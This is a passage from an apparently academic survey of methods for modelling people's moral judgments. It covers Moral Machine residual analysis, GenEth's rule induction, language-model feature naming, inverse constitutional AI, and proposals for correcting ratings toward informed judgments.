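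The inequality can also hold when the network shares the theory's error. Suppose the true share is 20 per cent and the theory and the network both predict 50. The middle term is then −1,800 and the last is 900, so the condition holds easily, but the smoothed residual is zero and the modeller sees nothing to correct. Nobody can calculate the inequality for real judgments, because *f* is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues instead trusted the network once it predicted held-out choices better than the theory did. This test excludes a network that makes all of the theory's mistakes, but the network could still share some of them.

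### The dilemma with 649 respondents

In one dilemma, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve and kill a dog and three cats instead. According to the records, 99.4 per cent of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The theory predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. This dilemma had the largest raw residual of any with at least 100 respondents, so a modeller who trusted the data would have started by looking for a principle that favours pets.

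Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which the same types of people faced an equal number of dogs and cats with no crossing signal. Between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of people chose to kill the humans in these dilemmas. The network's prediction is therefore much more believable than the recorded result.

However, the example does not fit the equations very well. With 649 respondents, random variation would usually move the result by no more than about 3 points, so it cannot explain a gap of more than 80. A fault in the records or a burst of automated answers is more likely. The network is useful here because it learns from similar dilemmas, so a result that resembles none of them has little effect on its predictions. But it might also miss a genuine exception of the kind particularists expect, where people really do judge one combination of victims differently from all similar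 ones. Giving the dilemma to new people would be an obvious check, but none of the study's experiments did this.

The second-largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which an old woman and a pregnant woman were crossing illegally, while a dog and a cat were crossing legally in the other lane. In the raw data, 5.1 per cent of 924 people chose to kill the women, whereas the theory predicted 59.1 per cent and the network 25.8 per cent. In 12 similar dilemmas, the figure ranged from 14.7 to 35.8 per cent. The theory was therefore badly wrong about this case, but by less than the raw data indicated.

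### A readable theory of the choices

The theory gives each group of pedestrians a total value:

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*n*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of characters of type *i* in the group, such as girls or dogs, and *u*ᵢ is the value of one of them. Each *f*ₘ is 1 if rule *m* applies to the group and 0 if it does not, and *λ*ₘ is the weight of that rule. The first version had two rules, which penalised a group if the car had to swerve to save it and if its members were crossing illegally. The probability that a visitor saves the left-hand group is

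*P*(left) = *e*^*v*(left) / (*e*^*v*(left) + *e*^*v*(right))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula from the kidney study with *e*^*v* as the score. With twenty character types and two rules, the theory had 22 weights, while the network had more than 3,000. The network received the same basic facts about each dilemma but could combine them in any way, and could even assign a girl on the left a different value from a girl on the right.

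*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier version of the study, shows how the theory went wrong with a case in which a car is heading for an old woman who is crossing illegally, while a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. In the data, 67 per cent of people saved the woman. The network predicted 62 per cent, and the theory predicted 31 per cent.

Made-up weights can reproduce the mistake. Suppose the woman is worth 0.5 and the cat 0.1, and the woman's total is reduced by 0.3 for swerving and 0.9 for crossing illegally. Her total is then −0.7 and the cat's is 0.1, so the formula predicts that 31 per cent of people will save her. If a new principle adds 1.5 to the human side whenever humans face animals, her total rises to 0.8 and the predicted share rises to 67 per cent.

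Agrawal and colleagues added principles like this in four rounds. All rows of the table except the last give their results on held-out dilemmas. Accuracy is the share of choices that the model predicted correctly. AUC measures how well the model ranked the choices, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Values only | 0.719 | 0.779 |
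| Values and rules | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| After round 1 | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| After round 2 | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| After round 3 | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| After round 4 (final theory) | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Table lookup (not held out) | 0.804 | 0.890 |

The table lookup predicts that everyone will give the most common recorded answer to each dilemma. The researchers use it as an upper limit, but they scored it on the same answers that it looks up, which inflates its score, especially for dilemmas with few respondents. If three people answer by tossing coins, the most common answer will match 75 per cent of their answers on average, although nobody could expect to predict more than half of them in advance. The real limit is therefore below 0.804. Unless its value is known, nobody can tell whether the network has found nearly all the predictable patterns or missed some.

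The values-only model had twenty weights and the rules-only model had two, because the website showed many kinds of victim and hardly any kinds of rule. The first two rows therefore also don't show that people care more about the value of lives than about rules.

In the earlier version of the study, the network predicted better than the simple theory only when it was trained on more than about 100,000 choices. With datasets the size of a large laboratory experiment, the theory predicted better.

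### Four rounds of new principles

In each of the five dilemmas with the largest smoothed residuals, animals crossed legally while a human crossed illegally in front of the car. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle favouring humans in any dilemma between humans and animals. Further down the list of residuals, they noticed dilemmas between young and old people and decided on a principle favouring the young.

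The two contrasts that the researchers had identified from the residuals were among the six that the website's designers had used to generate most of the dilemmas. The researchers then added all six, including the four, such as sex and group size, that they had not identified from the residuals.

The second round added distinctions missing from the designers' contrasts. It separated pregnant women and doctors from other people, divided age more finely, and treated choices between criminals and animals as a special case. The third and fourth rounds let the strength of each contrast depend on the crossing signal and on whether the car had to swerve.

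The final theory matches the network's accuracy with 211 weights, the original 22 plus nine for each of 21 contrasts. Every weight has a name, so the theory is much easier to inspect than the network, but 211 weights are not a small set of principles. The 189 added weights raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and the first six of them accounted for a third of that gain.

The weights are also hard to interpret individually. In the final theory, a dog has a value of 0.333 and an old man 0.271. This does not mean that visitors preferred dogs to old men, because a separate principle about humans and animals adds 1.034 to the human side. In a rival model without that principle, the dog has a value of 0.152 and the old man 0.263. The modeller's decision to express a preference as a principle therefore changes what the theory seems to imply about the value of a life, even if its predictions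 hardly change.

### Testing three of the effects on new people

Searching a large dataset for patterns can turn up coincidences, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in experiments with new people. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people online.

In the first experiment, people chose to save either a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. As predicted, people saved criminals less often than the other humans in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. The researchers call this criminal dehumanization, because people seem not to give criminals the usual priority over animals. But at least 63 per cent saved the criminal in every version. The effect was also smaller than in the Moral Machine data, where the gaps ranged from 22 to 35 points and the majority often saved the dog.

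Other explanations are possible, such as a wish to punish criminals or a belief that saving them is worse for society. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the low value their theory gives criminals already covers these. That is true only if such motives count equally against a criminal no matter who is on the other side of the dilemma, as the additive formula assumes.

The second experiment tested whether people blame children less than adults for crossing illegally. Each person chose whether to save a child or an old person, or chose between the same two with an adult added to each side. An additive theory predicts no change, since the extra adults cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, however, when the young side was crossing illegally, it was saved less often if it included an adult. The researchers predicted a difference in the four comparisons where the young side crossed illegally and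 none in the other eight.

Two of the 12 predictions failed. The researchers predicted a difference for females crossing illegally when the car was heading for the young side, but it was not significant (*p* = 0.152). They predicted no difference for males crossing legally in front of the car, but found a significant one (*p* = 0.013).

These failures are more serious than they look from a score of ten out of 12. When the car was heading for the young side, legality made almost no difference to the effect of adding adults. Adding them changed the result by 7 points for males and 5 for females if that side was crossing illegally, and by 6 and 4 if legally. The predicted pattern is clear only when the car was heading for the old person, with changes of 6 and 8 points for illegal crossing and about 1 point for legal crossing.

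The text and the original data both indicate that the young side does worse with an adult, but the column labels in the supplementary results imply the opposite. This is probably a labelling error, which anyone could check against the researchers' published data.

In the third experiment, the streets had no crossing signal, so it was unclear whether anyone was breaking the law. The researchers predicted that people would give the benefit of the doubt to a woman or an athlete in front of the car, but not to a man or a large person. If people were neutral about the missing signal, they would save someone at a rate halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing.

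All eight predictions succeeded. For example, when an adult man was in front of the car, 14 per cent saved him, compared with a halfway rate of 25 per cent. When an adult woman was in front of it, 55 per cent saved her, which was not significantly different from the halfway rate of 50 per cent. However, four of the eight predictions were that there would be no significant difference, and finding none is weak evidence that the true rates are equal. The researchers suggest that people look for reasons to blame the person they value less, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

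In the experiments, two of the effects and part of the third appeared again with new participants. But the researchers made the dilemmas with the website's own design tool, and participants again had to choose which side to kill. When Bigman and Gray allowed people to answer that a car should treat men and women equally, almost everyone did. The results of the third experiment may also depend on the forced choice.

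### How much came from the modellers

The first round is the clearest evidence of modeller bias, because the method partly recovered the design of the website. The designers' contrasts had produced very many scenes that differed mainly in age, sex or number, so a theory that handled any of those differences badly would produce a visible group of errors. Agrawal and colleagues found two such groups, recognised them as the designers' contrasts, and added the other four.

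On the other hand, the researchers had not told visitors about the contrasts or built them into the network. The network's only inputs were the characters on each side, the position of the car and the state of the crossing signal. It had to consider all the characters together to recognise that a dilemma set humans against animals. When the researchers added the six contrasts as inputs, the network's predictions improved with small datasets but not with large ones. This suggests that, with enough data, the network had already learned the contrasts or something equivalent, though nobody examined its internal workings to check. In later rounds, the researchers also found effects that the designers had not built in, such as the special treatment of criminals. The residuals therefore contained real information about visitors' choices, but only about features that the website had recorded.

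The researchers chose the names of the principles themselves. They called each of the six additions "deontological", which they define as a moral rule independent of consequences. That is a strange label for a principle in favour of saving the larger group, which is very close to utilitarianism. A preference for the young could also be about consequences, because children usually have more years left to live.

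Their "Utilitarian" model is equally misnamed, since it can value an executive above a homeless person. An earlier version of the study included a model that gave every character equal weight, which was right only 57.1 per cent of the time. Even this is not a fair test of utilitarianism, because the model had no basis for a prediction when the groups were the same size. The labels don't affect the predictions, but a reader who took them literally would get a distorted picture of which moral theory people follow.

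More than one principle can also explain the same residual. The dilemmas that led to the first principle were choices between humans crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. The researchers concluded that people give humans priority over animals, but they could have concluded that breaking a traffic law counts for less when the alternative victim is an animal. Both principles explain the errors in those dilemmas, though only the first would also increase support for humans when there is no signal. Later rounds added weights closer to the second principle, which reduced the advantage over animals for humans who crossed legally and helped humans who crossed illegally.

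Agrawal and colleagues defend human judgment at this step because it connects new principles to earlier research and helps to exclude meaningless patterns. They cite a medical model that had learned to recognise hospitals instead of diagnosing patients. They also tried an automatic method, which started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three inputs, and repeatedly removed those that were not statistically significant. After 14 rounds it had 181 features and an accuracy of 0.758, while the researchers reached 0.760 in one round with 28 features. However, the automatic method could not have found the researchers' contrasts, because each depends on at least twenty inputs and the method combined at most three. Its lower accuracy therefore reflects its more limited set of features as well as the absence of human judgment.

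Some of the new principles may also compensate for a mistake in the formula. The theory assumes that five people are worth five times as much as one. If visitors care less about each additional person, the additive formula will make systematic errors in dilemmas about numbers, and a special weight for the larger group may reduce those errors without corresponding to any moral principle. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may be wrong. A network is less vulnerable to this problem. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) compared a network with a standard statistical model on simulated Moral Machine respondents. The network predicted better when the statistical model's assumptions did not match the respondents.

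Finally, Agrawal and colleagues let the modeller decide when to stop, and they stopped when the theory and the network had the closest overall scores. The two can have similar overall scores but disagree widely about particular cases. In the fourth round, the researchers were still listing dilemmas such as one with 175 respondents, for which the theory predicted 56 per cent, the network predicted 28 per cent and the recorded figure was 27 per cent.

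The procedure does make these decisions easier to check, because a team with a different moral theory could start from the same network and test whether its principles reach 0.768 with fewer weights.

### Later uses of the method

Some of the same researchers soon addressed the problem of the fixed formula in a study of gambling. Most theories of risky choice assume a particular equation for how the value of money grows with its amount. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) let a network learn that relationship while keeping the rest of the theory fixed. A modeller of moral judgments could do the same for the value of additional lives, which would show whether a separate principle about numbers is still needed. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026)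 reports that other researchers have used networks, including one trained on 82.8 million moves in a board game, to find errors in theories of planning.

The original method needs a huge dataset for every new topic. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took a language model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. They then used the resulting model, Centaur, to correct a theory of how people choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of different reliability. Fewer than 100 people had taken part in that experiment, far too few to train a separate network.

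The theory, proposed by another language model, was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this theory got wrong. In all of them, people had chosen a product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The AIC, a measure of poor fit with a penalty for extra parameters, fell from 181.7 to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5.

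In that study, people still had to spot the pattern in the errors, which Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call the "method of staring" in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. They instead gave a language model the cases the theory had failed to predict and had it rewrite the theory's program code. After five rounds on the same product task, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best was again 71.7.

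Applying a general model like Centaur to moral judgments would be riskier. Centaur did predict choices in a moral experiment outside its training data. But Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data and found that good performance on familiar experiments did not guarantee good performance on new ones. All 14 predicted new participants better than the best ordinary language model in the study on experiments from the training set, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Oh and Gobet conclude that such a model can reliably indicate how predictable people are only in the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

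Critics have also reported that Centaur keeps most of its accuracy when it is given only a person's earlier choices. Hiding the details of the options and outcomes removed 75.7 per cent of what Oh and Gobet's own models had learned, so those models depended heavily on the content of the task. But a model that is given earlier choices can partly predict a person's next answer from their habits. If it outperforms a moral theory that uses only the case itself, the reason may be those habits rather than a principle missing from the theory. Before adding a principle, the modeller should check whether the gap remains when the model is not given the person's earlier answers.

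## Programs that propose the principles themselves

In the Moral Machine study, Agrawal and colleagues wrote each new principle themselves after looking at the theory's errors. Programs can also propose principles. Some search for a logical rule that fits the verdicts, while more recent ones use a language model to name the relevant features or write whole principles in English.

### Rules from ethicists' verdicts

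In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that infers rules from ethicists' verdicts by inductive logic programming, a search for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and exclude all the negative ones. One topic is when a car's automatic system should take control from the driver. In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. In case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing in the way. The ethicists judged that the system should leave the driver in control in case 1 and take control in case 2.

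An ethicist also scores how far each option satisfies or violates each duty.

| | Prevent collisions | Stay in lane | Respect the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver in control (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Difference** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Case 2: take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
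| **Difference** | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Each row of differences is a positive example, and the same row with its signs reversed is a negative one. GenEth starts with a rule that accepts every comparison, then raises the minimum difference on each duty until the rule rejects the negative examples. After case 1, the rule requires only that the better option is not 2 points worse on autonomy. Case 2 breaks this rule, because there the better option is 2 points worse on autonomy. GenEth therefore adds an alternative, and the rule becomes

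(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1

where "lane" and "autonomy" stand for the first option's score minus the second's.

Different principles can fit the same two verdicts and still disagree about new cases. Suppose the driver drifts only slightly, so that taking control improves the lane score by 1 point instead of 2. The first half of the rule then favours leaving the driver alone and the second half favours taking control, which GenEth treats as a tie. A weighted sum of the two differences fits the verdicts equally well, but its result in this case depends on the weights. If staying in lane counts 1.5 times as much as autonomy, taking control scores −0.5 and is the worse option, but if it counts three times as much, taking control scores 1 and is the better one. Anderson and Anderson prefer logical rules partly because they had shown in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture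 some of the ways duties interact.

From six driving cases, GenEth produced a rule with five alternative clauses, which is barely shorter than the list of verdicts. One clause accepts any option that does better at staying in lane, whatever else it does. If the driver has left the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automatic system would steer back and hit the pedestrian, that clause accepts steering back. Another clause accepts leaving the driver alone because it prevents harm, so the result is a tie. Anderson and Anderson say that more cases would refine the rule, and if an ethicist entered this one, GenEth would have to add a condition to the faulty clause. A reader can still find the fault by reading the rule, which would be impossible with a neural network.

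GenEth has no built-in list of duties. Anderson and Anderson describe it as committed only to representing cases by their features, the degree of each feature, and duties to increase or reduce those features. But this is already close to Ross's theory, in which several duties can conflict. Ross left open which duty prevails, and GenEth works this out from the verdicts. The link to Ross is explicit in MedEthEx, an earlier medical system by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, which started from three "prima facie duties". These could combine in 18 ways in the type of dilemma they studied, and a rule learned from four training cases covered the rest.

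Describing cases in this way also excludes some theories. Every clause sets only minimums, so doing better on a duty can never count against an act, though holists about reasons think it sometimes does. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the user for a new feature or a finer scale. Ethicists who began with happiness as the only feature would therefore have to add another duty or withdraw a verdict once they judged that a promise should outweigh greater happiness.

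To test GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions on four topics to five ethicists, who gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. GenEth had already learned from 60 per cent of the cases in the questions. One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. The choice of topics probably raised agreement too, since Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. The most disputed topic was whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment.

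### Features named by a language model

GenEth relies on an ethicist to name every feature. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) give that task to a language model. They wrote 300 short scenarios with help from GPT-4, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. The actions come from three of Bernard Gert's ten moral rules. The 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, each judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support".

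The program first groups scenarios about the same action by how people rated them, without looking at the content. If *p* is the share of raters who gave each answer for a new scenario and *q* the corresponding share for an existing group, the program calculates

*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

which is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. The scenario joins the closest group if *D* is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 18 per cent of raters blamed the farmer, 24 per cent were neutral and 59 per cent supported him. The group it joined averages 8, 33 and 59 per cent, so *D* is about 0.06. The program also merges groups that become too similar, and it ended with between four and six groups for each action.

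The researchers chose the threshold of 0.12 by testing the program on artificial samples of 1,000 ratings, but each real scenario had only about 17 ratings. By a standard approximation, chance alone would push roughly one scenario in eight over the threshold, even if its true shares exactly matched an existing group's. Merging may correct some of these errors, but others could lead the language model to search for a moral difference between groups that differ only by chance.

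Next, a language model reads the scenarios in each group and names five short features that they share and other groups lack. The instructions rule out moral terms such as "justified" and "unfair", so the program can find a principle about stealing food in an emergency but not one about unfair theft. The same model then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario. Finally, the program weights each feature by how well it helps predict a scenario's group, then predicts the most common verdict in that group.

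For stealing, the features included "urgent need", which could belong in a moral principle, but also "fruit from stall" and "smartphone after hours", which seem to describe individual scenarios. The model also marked features unreliably. It marked "A father steals food to feed his starving children" as theft from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria, although the sentence mentions none of these. It also marked "armed attacker" in the case of the farmer who shot a stranger who was only walking towards a barn. If that label means the stranger was armed, the model added the fact that would do most to excuse the shooting.

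Morlat and colleagues report that the method matched the majority verdict in about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with 30 per cent when the same language models were simply asked for a verdict. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the lower figure appears to count answers in the wrong format as mistakes. One of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, often failed to give one of the three permitted answers, but Qwen3-Next 80B always gave one, so it allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the percentage of majority verdicts that Qwen matched, averaged over the prompts. It also includes results with features that the researchers wrote themselves.

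| Action | Qwen asked directly | Method using Qwen | Method with researchers' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15 | 67 | 90 |
| Killing to protect | 54 | 91 | 44 |
| Stealing | 34 | 79 | 74 |
| Illegal protest | 62 | 54 | 94 |
| Lying to support someone | 59 | 35 | 32 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44 | 31 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 59 | 59 |

The improvement for Qwen is about 15 percentage points, all from three of the six actions. For the two kinds of lie, the method did about as well as picking one of the three verdicts at random. The features Qwen named and those the researchers wrote did equally well on average, but the researchers' features worked much better for protests and much worse for killing to protect someone. Both sets therefore probably missed something that mattered to the raters.

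The held-out test is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers fitted the weights 25 times, each time holding back two of the 50 scenarios for an action. But the language model appears to have seen all 50, already sorted into groups, when it named the features. A feature such as "smartphone after hours" could then help predict a held-out scenario because the model had taken the feature from that scenario.

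### Inverse constitutional AI

A language model can also write whole principles. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge the answers of the model they are training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process. They start with people's choices between pairs of answers and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. If *p* stands for the people's choices and *p*(*c*) for the choices of a model that follows the list *c*, the aim is to

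maximise agreement(*p*, *p*(*c*)), where *c* has at most *n* principles.

Given pairs of answers and the one a person preferred in each, a language model proposes principles that could explain the preferences, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program drops principles that are wrong at least as often as they are right, or that apply to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top *n*. Most of the data concern which answer is better rather than which act is right, though one dataset, PRISM, covers controversial questions about values.

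Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on invented preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The resulting lists often came close to these principles, although a language model has no particular reason to prefer lemon to raspberry. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers that people had compared. The list made almost no difference on held-out pairs, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices without it. So they reversed every choice, and used 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing. On the test pairs, GPT-4o matched 34 per cent of the reversed choices without a list and 61 per cent with one.

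The reversed data are the better evidence that the lists contain information about the choices, since the reversed choices go against GPT-4o's own preferences. But in a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the reversed choices, even with lists written by GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude models followed one of these lists better than GPT-3.5 did, though still with some loss. How well a list works therefore depends partly on the model that uses it.

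Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. On about 5,100 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 per cent of the choices to which it applied. Few people would endorse that principle, and the researchers do not claim that anyone followed it. People may have wanted more information and accepted the extra length. The researchers say that there is rarely only one good list of principles, and warn that someone could pick whichever list supports a prejudice about a group of people.

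### Lists without instructions for combining them

A list of principles does not determine what to do when the principles conflict, which is also a problem for Ross's duties. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much this matters. They used six language models to produce lists of 30 principles from three sets of preferences. They then applied the same lists in several ways, including giving the whole list to a language model, counting the principles' votes, and following the applicable principle that had been most accurate in training.

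On held-out pairs, the language models matched 64.5 per cent of the choices, majority voting 60.7 per cent and the most accurate principle 60.1 per cent, where guessing would match half. Despite their similar accuracy, majority voting and the most accurate principle chose different answers in about one pair in six. The difference between these two procedures is familiar from moral theory. If two principles favour breaking a promise and a more reliable one favours keeping it, majority voting favours breaking it and the other procedure favours keeping it. Because the two procedures matched almost the same share of choices, these preferences hardly help a modeller to choose between them.

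The language models had an advantage because they could fill gaps in the list with their own preferences. They agreed with majority voting, which cannot do this, on only 73.4 per cent of pairs. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that some of the accuracy comes from the model rather than the list.

They also tried to improve the lists with ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and shows the language model where mediocre ones succeed and fail so that it can rewrite them. The original method had produced narrow principles such as "select the response that includes more specific hashtags". ICAI+ produced broader ones with exceptions, including one that favours correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Scores rose to 64.6 per cent for majority voting and 65.5 per cent for the language models, and the two now agreed on 78.4 per cent of pairs.

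This is an improvement, because a simple count of votes now does nearly as well as a language model. But someone still has to decide when the exceptions become too detailed, a problem Sidgwick would have recognised from his work on promises.

Clifford and colleagues mention two other successors. A 2025 method by Movva and colleagues replaces the original series of language-model steps with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into recurring features. In a 2026 method by Kingslin and colleagues, a language model plays several characters who debate the principles.

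### Whether the bias has moved

The lemon ice cream and the reversed choices show that language models do more than repeat their own opinions when they propose principles. But how they word a principle and how they interpret it both affect the result. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to different models. When both models in a pair considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time, whereas a single model agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time when asked again. About eight points of disagreement therefore come from differences between models, on top of the considerable inconsistency within each one. ICAI+ raised agreement between models only to 73.0 per cent.

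Different models can also write very different lists. On PRISM, lists from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same held-out accuracy, 65.7 and 66.0 per cent. DeepSeek's list favoured answers that express understanding of the user's concern and consider personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invite further discussion and give practical advice about managing cash flow. Someone might conclude from the first list alone that people value empathy, and from the second alone that they want practical help.

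However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of which model proposes the principles. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini also applied the principles they had proposed, so either step could have influenced which ones were kept. Clifford and colleagues also chose this pair of lists because their accuracy was so similar. The figure of 80.5 per cent measures how consistently a model applies principles. Without also measuring how similar a model's lists would be if it proposed them twice, we cannot tell how much of the difference between DeepSeek's and GPT-4o-mini's lists comes from the models and how much from chance.

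Morlat and colleagues also tried three language models, and average accuracy was similar with all three, between 57 and 60 per cent. But each model both named the features and marked them in the scenarios, and the comparison does not show whether the models named the same features. None of these studies changes only the model that proposes the principles.

The existing evidence therefore suggests that some of the bias has moved into the language model, but does not show how much. The modeller's choices also remain a source of bias. In GenEth, the ethicist chooses the duties and the scores, which critics can at least read and dispute. In the newer methods, the modeller chooses the proposing model, its instructions and the length of the list, but critics cannot see why the model produces one wording rather than another.

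The newer methods have the practical advantage of being cheap to repeat. Clifford and colleagues estimate that all the results in their paper cost about $250 in model fees. A modeller could therefore have many models each propose several lists of principles from the same ratings, and use one fixed procedure to apply them all. Agreement between the lists would still be weak evidence, because language models learn from much of the same text. People with rival moral theories should therefore write lists too.

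## Correcting the judgments as well as fitting them

Most programs that learn from moral ratings, including those that write principles in English, count as successful when they match the ratings. Moral theorists often want principles to correct judgments as well. In reflective equilibrium, for example, someone who adopts a principle may decide that a few of their earlier verdicts were mistakes. A program rewarded only for matching ratings gains nothing by rejecting any of them as mistaken.

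### Why fitting preserves mistakes

Suppose 100 people judge whether Malory was wrong to break the promise to Chris, and 60 say yes. Twenty of the 60 skimmed the story, missed the burst pipes, and would have said no if they had noticed them. A typical program predicts that a share *q* of people will say yes, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

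The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when *q* is 0.6. If everyone had read the story properly, the share would have been 0.4, but predicting 0.4 gives a higher loss of 0.754. Training therefore pushes the program towards the careless answer. Testing on held-out cases does not reveal the problem, because people who skim one story probably skim others.

Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes, but not a mistake that a fifth of people regularly make. Using a neural network to smooth out noise, as in the Moral Machine study, has the same limit. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a well-trained model can only mimic the people who supplied its data, as they were at the time. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on ratings from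 those places could predict the prejudice very accurately.

### When to overrule a rating

If a modeller discards every rating that conflicts with a favoured theory, the resulting principles will come from the theory. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, instead look for reasons for correction that the raters themselves would accept. Most people agree that moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias, and they criticise each other's judgments on these grounds. The raters who missed the burst pipes would probably agree to withdraw their answers. A rater who read the whole story and still thinks that promises are sacred would not, and the modeller has no grounds on this list to overrule them.

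The idea has a precedent in American law. Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in 1976 that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a study from the same year that they think confirmed his claim. They want to use machine learning to make a similar prediction: what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial.

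Philosophers call an imaginary person with these qualities an ideal observer. Some define a wrong act as one that ideal observers would disapprove of. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that such disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong, and accept that ideal observers might sometimes be mistaken.

Disagreeing with the majority is not, and should not be, one of their errors. Talat and colleagues note that disagreement helped bring about the abolition of slavery. A program that treated unusual verdicts as mistakes would have wrongly corrected the early abolitionists' judgments about slavery.

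### From a list of features to a fitted model

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg developed their procedure for allocating kidneys. They describe a surgeon who learned at three in the morning that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient, with no time to read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some of the patients more than others. A program that had learned how he judges such cases when rested could give him a second opinion.

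Like Freedman and colleagues' study, the procedure starts by asking people which features should and should not influence who gets a kidney, but the researchers plan to survey medical staff as well as the public. They then clarify the answers, merge duplicates and add features that philosophers have proposed but respondents did not mention. They concede that this editing requires assumptions and can introduce bias. To limit that bias, they show the edited list to new respondents, who can object to features or suggest others.

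In early results, race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance were considered irrelevant. Almost everyone accepted seven features as relevant: urgency, time on the waiting list, the chance of success, age, current health, life expectancy, and quality of life after the transplant. Most people also wanted to count smoking, drinking and drug use, before and after the diagnosis. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependents.

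People are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should weigh, so the researchers next ask them to choose between patients. Three features can conflict in three ways, since any one of them can favour one patient while the remaining two favour the other. In general, *n* features produce 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 conflicts. The seven widely accepted features produce 63, and adding smoking, drinking and drug use before and after diagnosis makes 4,095, even if each feature can differ in only one way. The researchers therefore have to select the most informative conflicts. They also let people flip a coin instead of choosing, which helps show which differences people consider significant.

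Finally, a program learns to predict each person's choices from the features on the list. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not expect a fixed weight for each feature to be enough. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, for instance, but less so, or not at all, if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Because the features have ordinary names, the researchers can compare what people say should matter with what influences their choices.

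### Correcting for ignorance and confusion

So far, the program predicts what people say. To find out what they would say if they knew more, the researchers propose giving different groups no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot, and measuring how their choices change. Awad and colleagues remark in *Computational ethics* that most people have no idea, for example, how painful and inconvenient dialysis is for patients waiting for a kidney.

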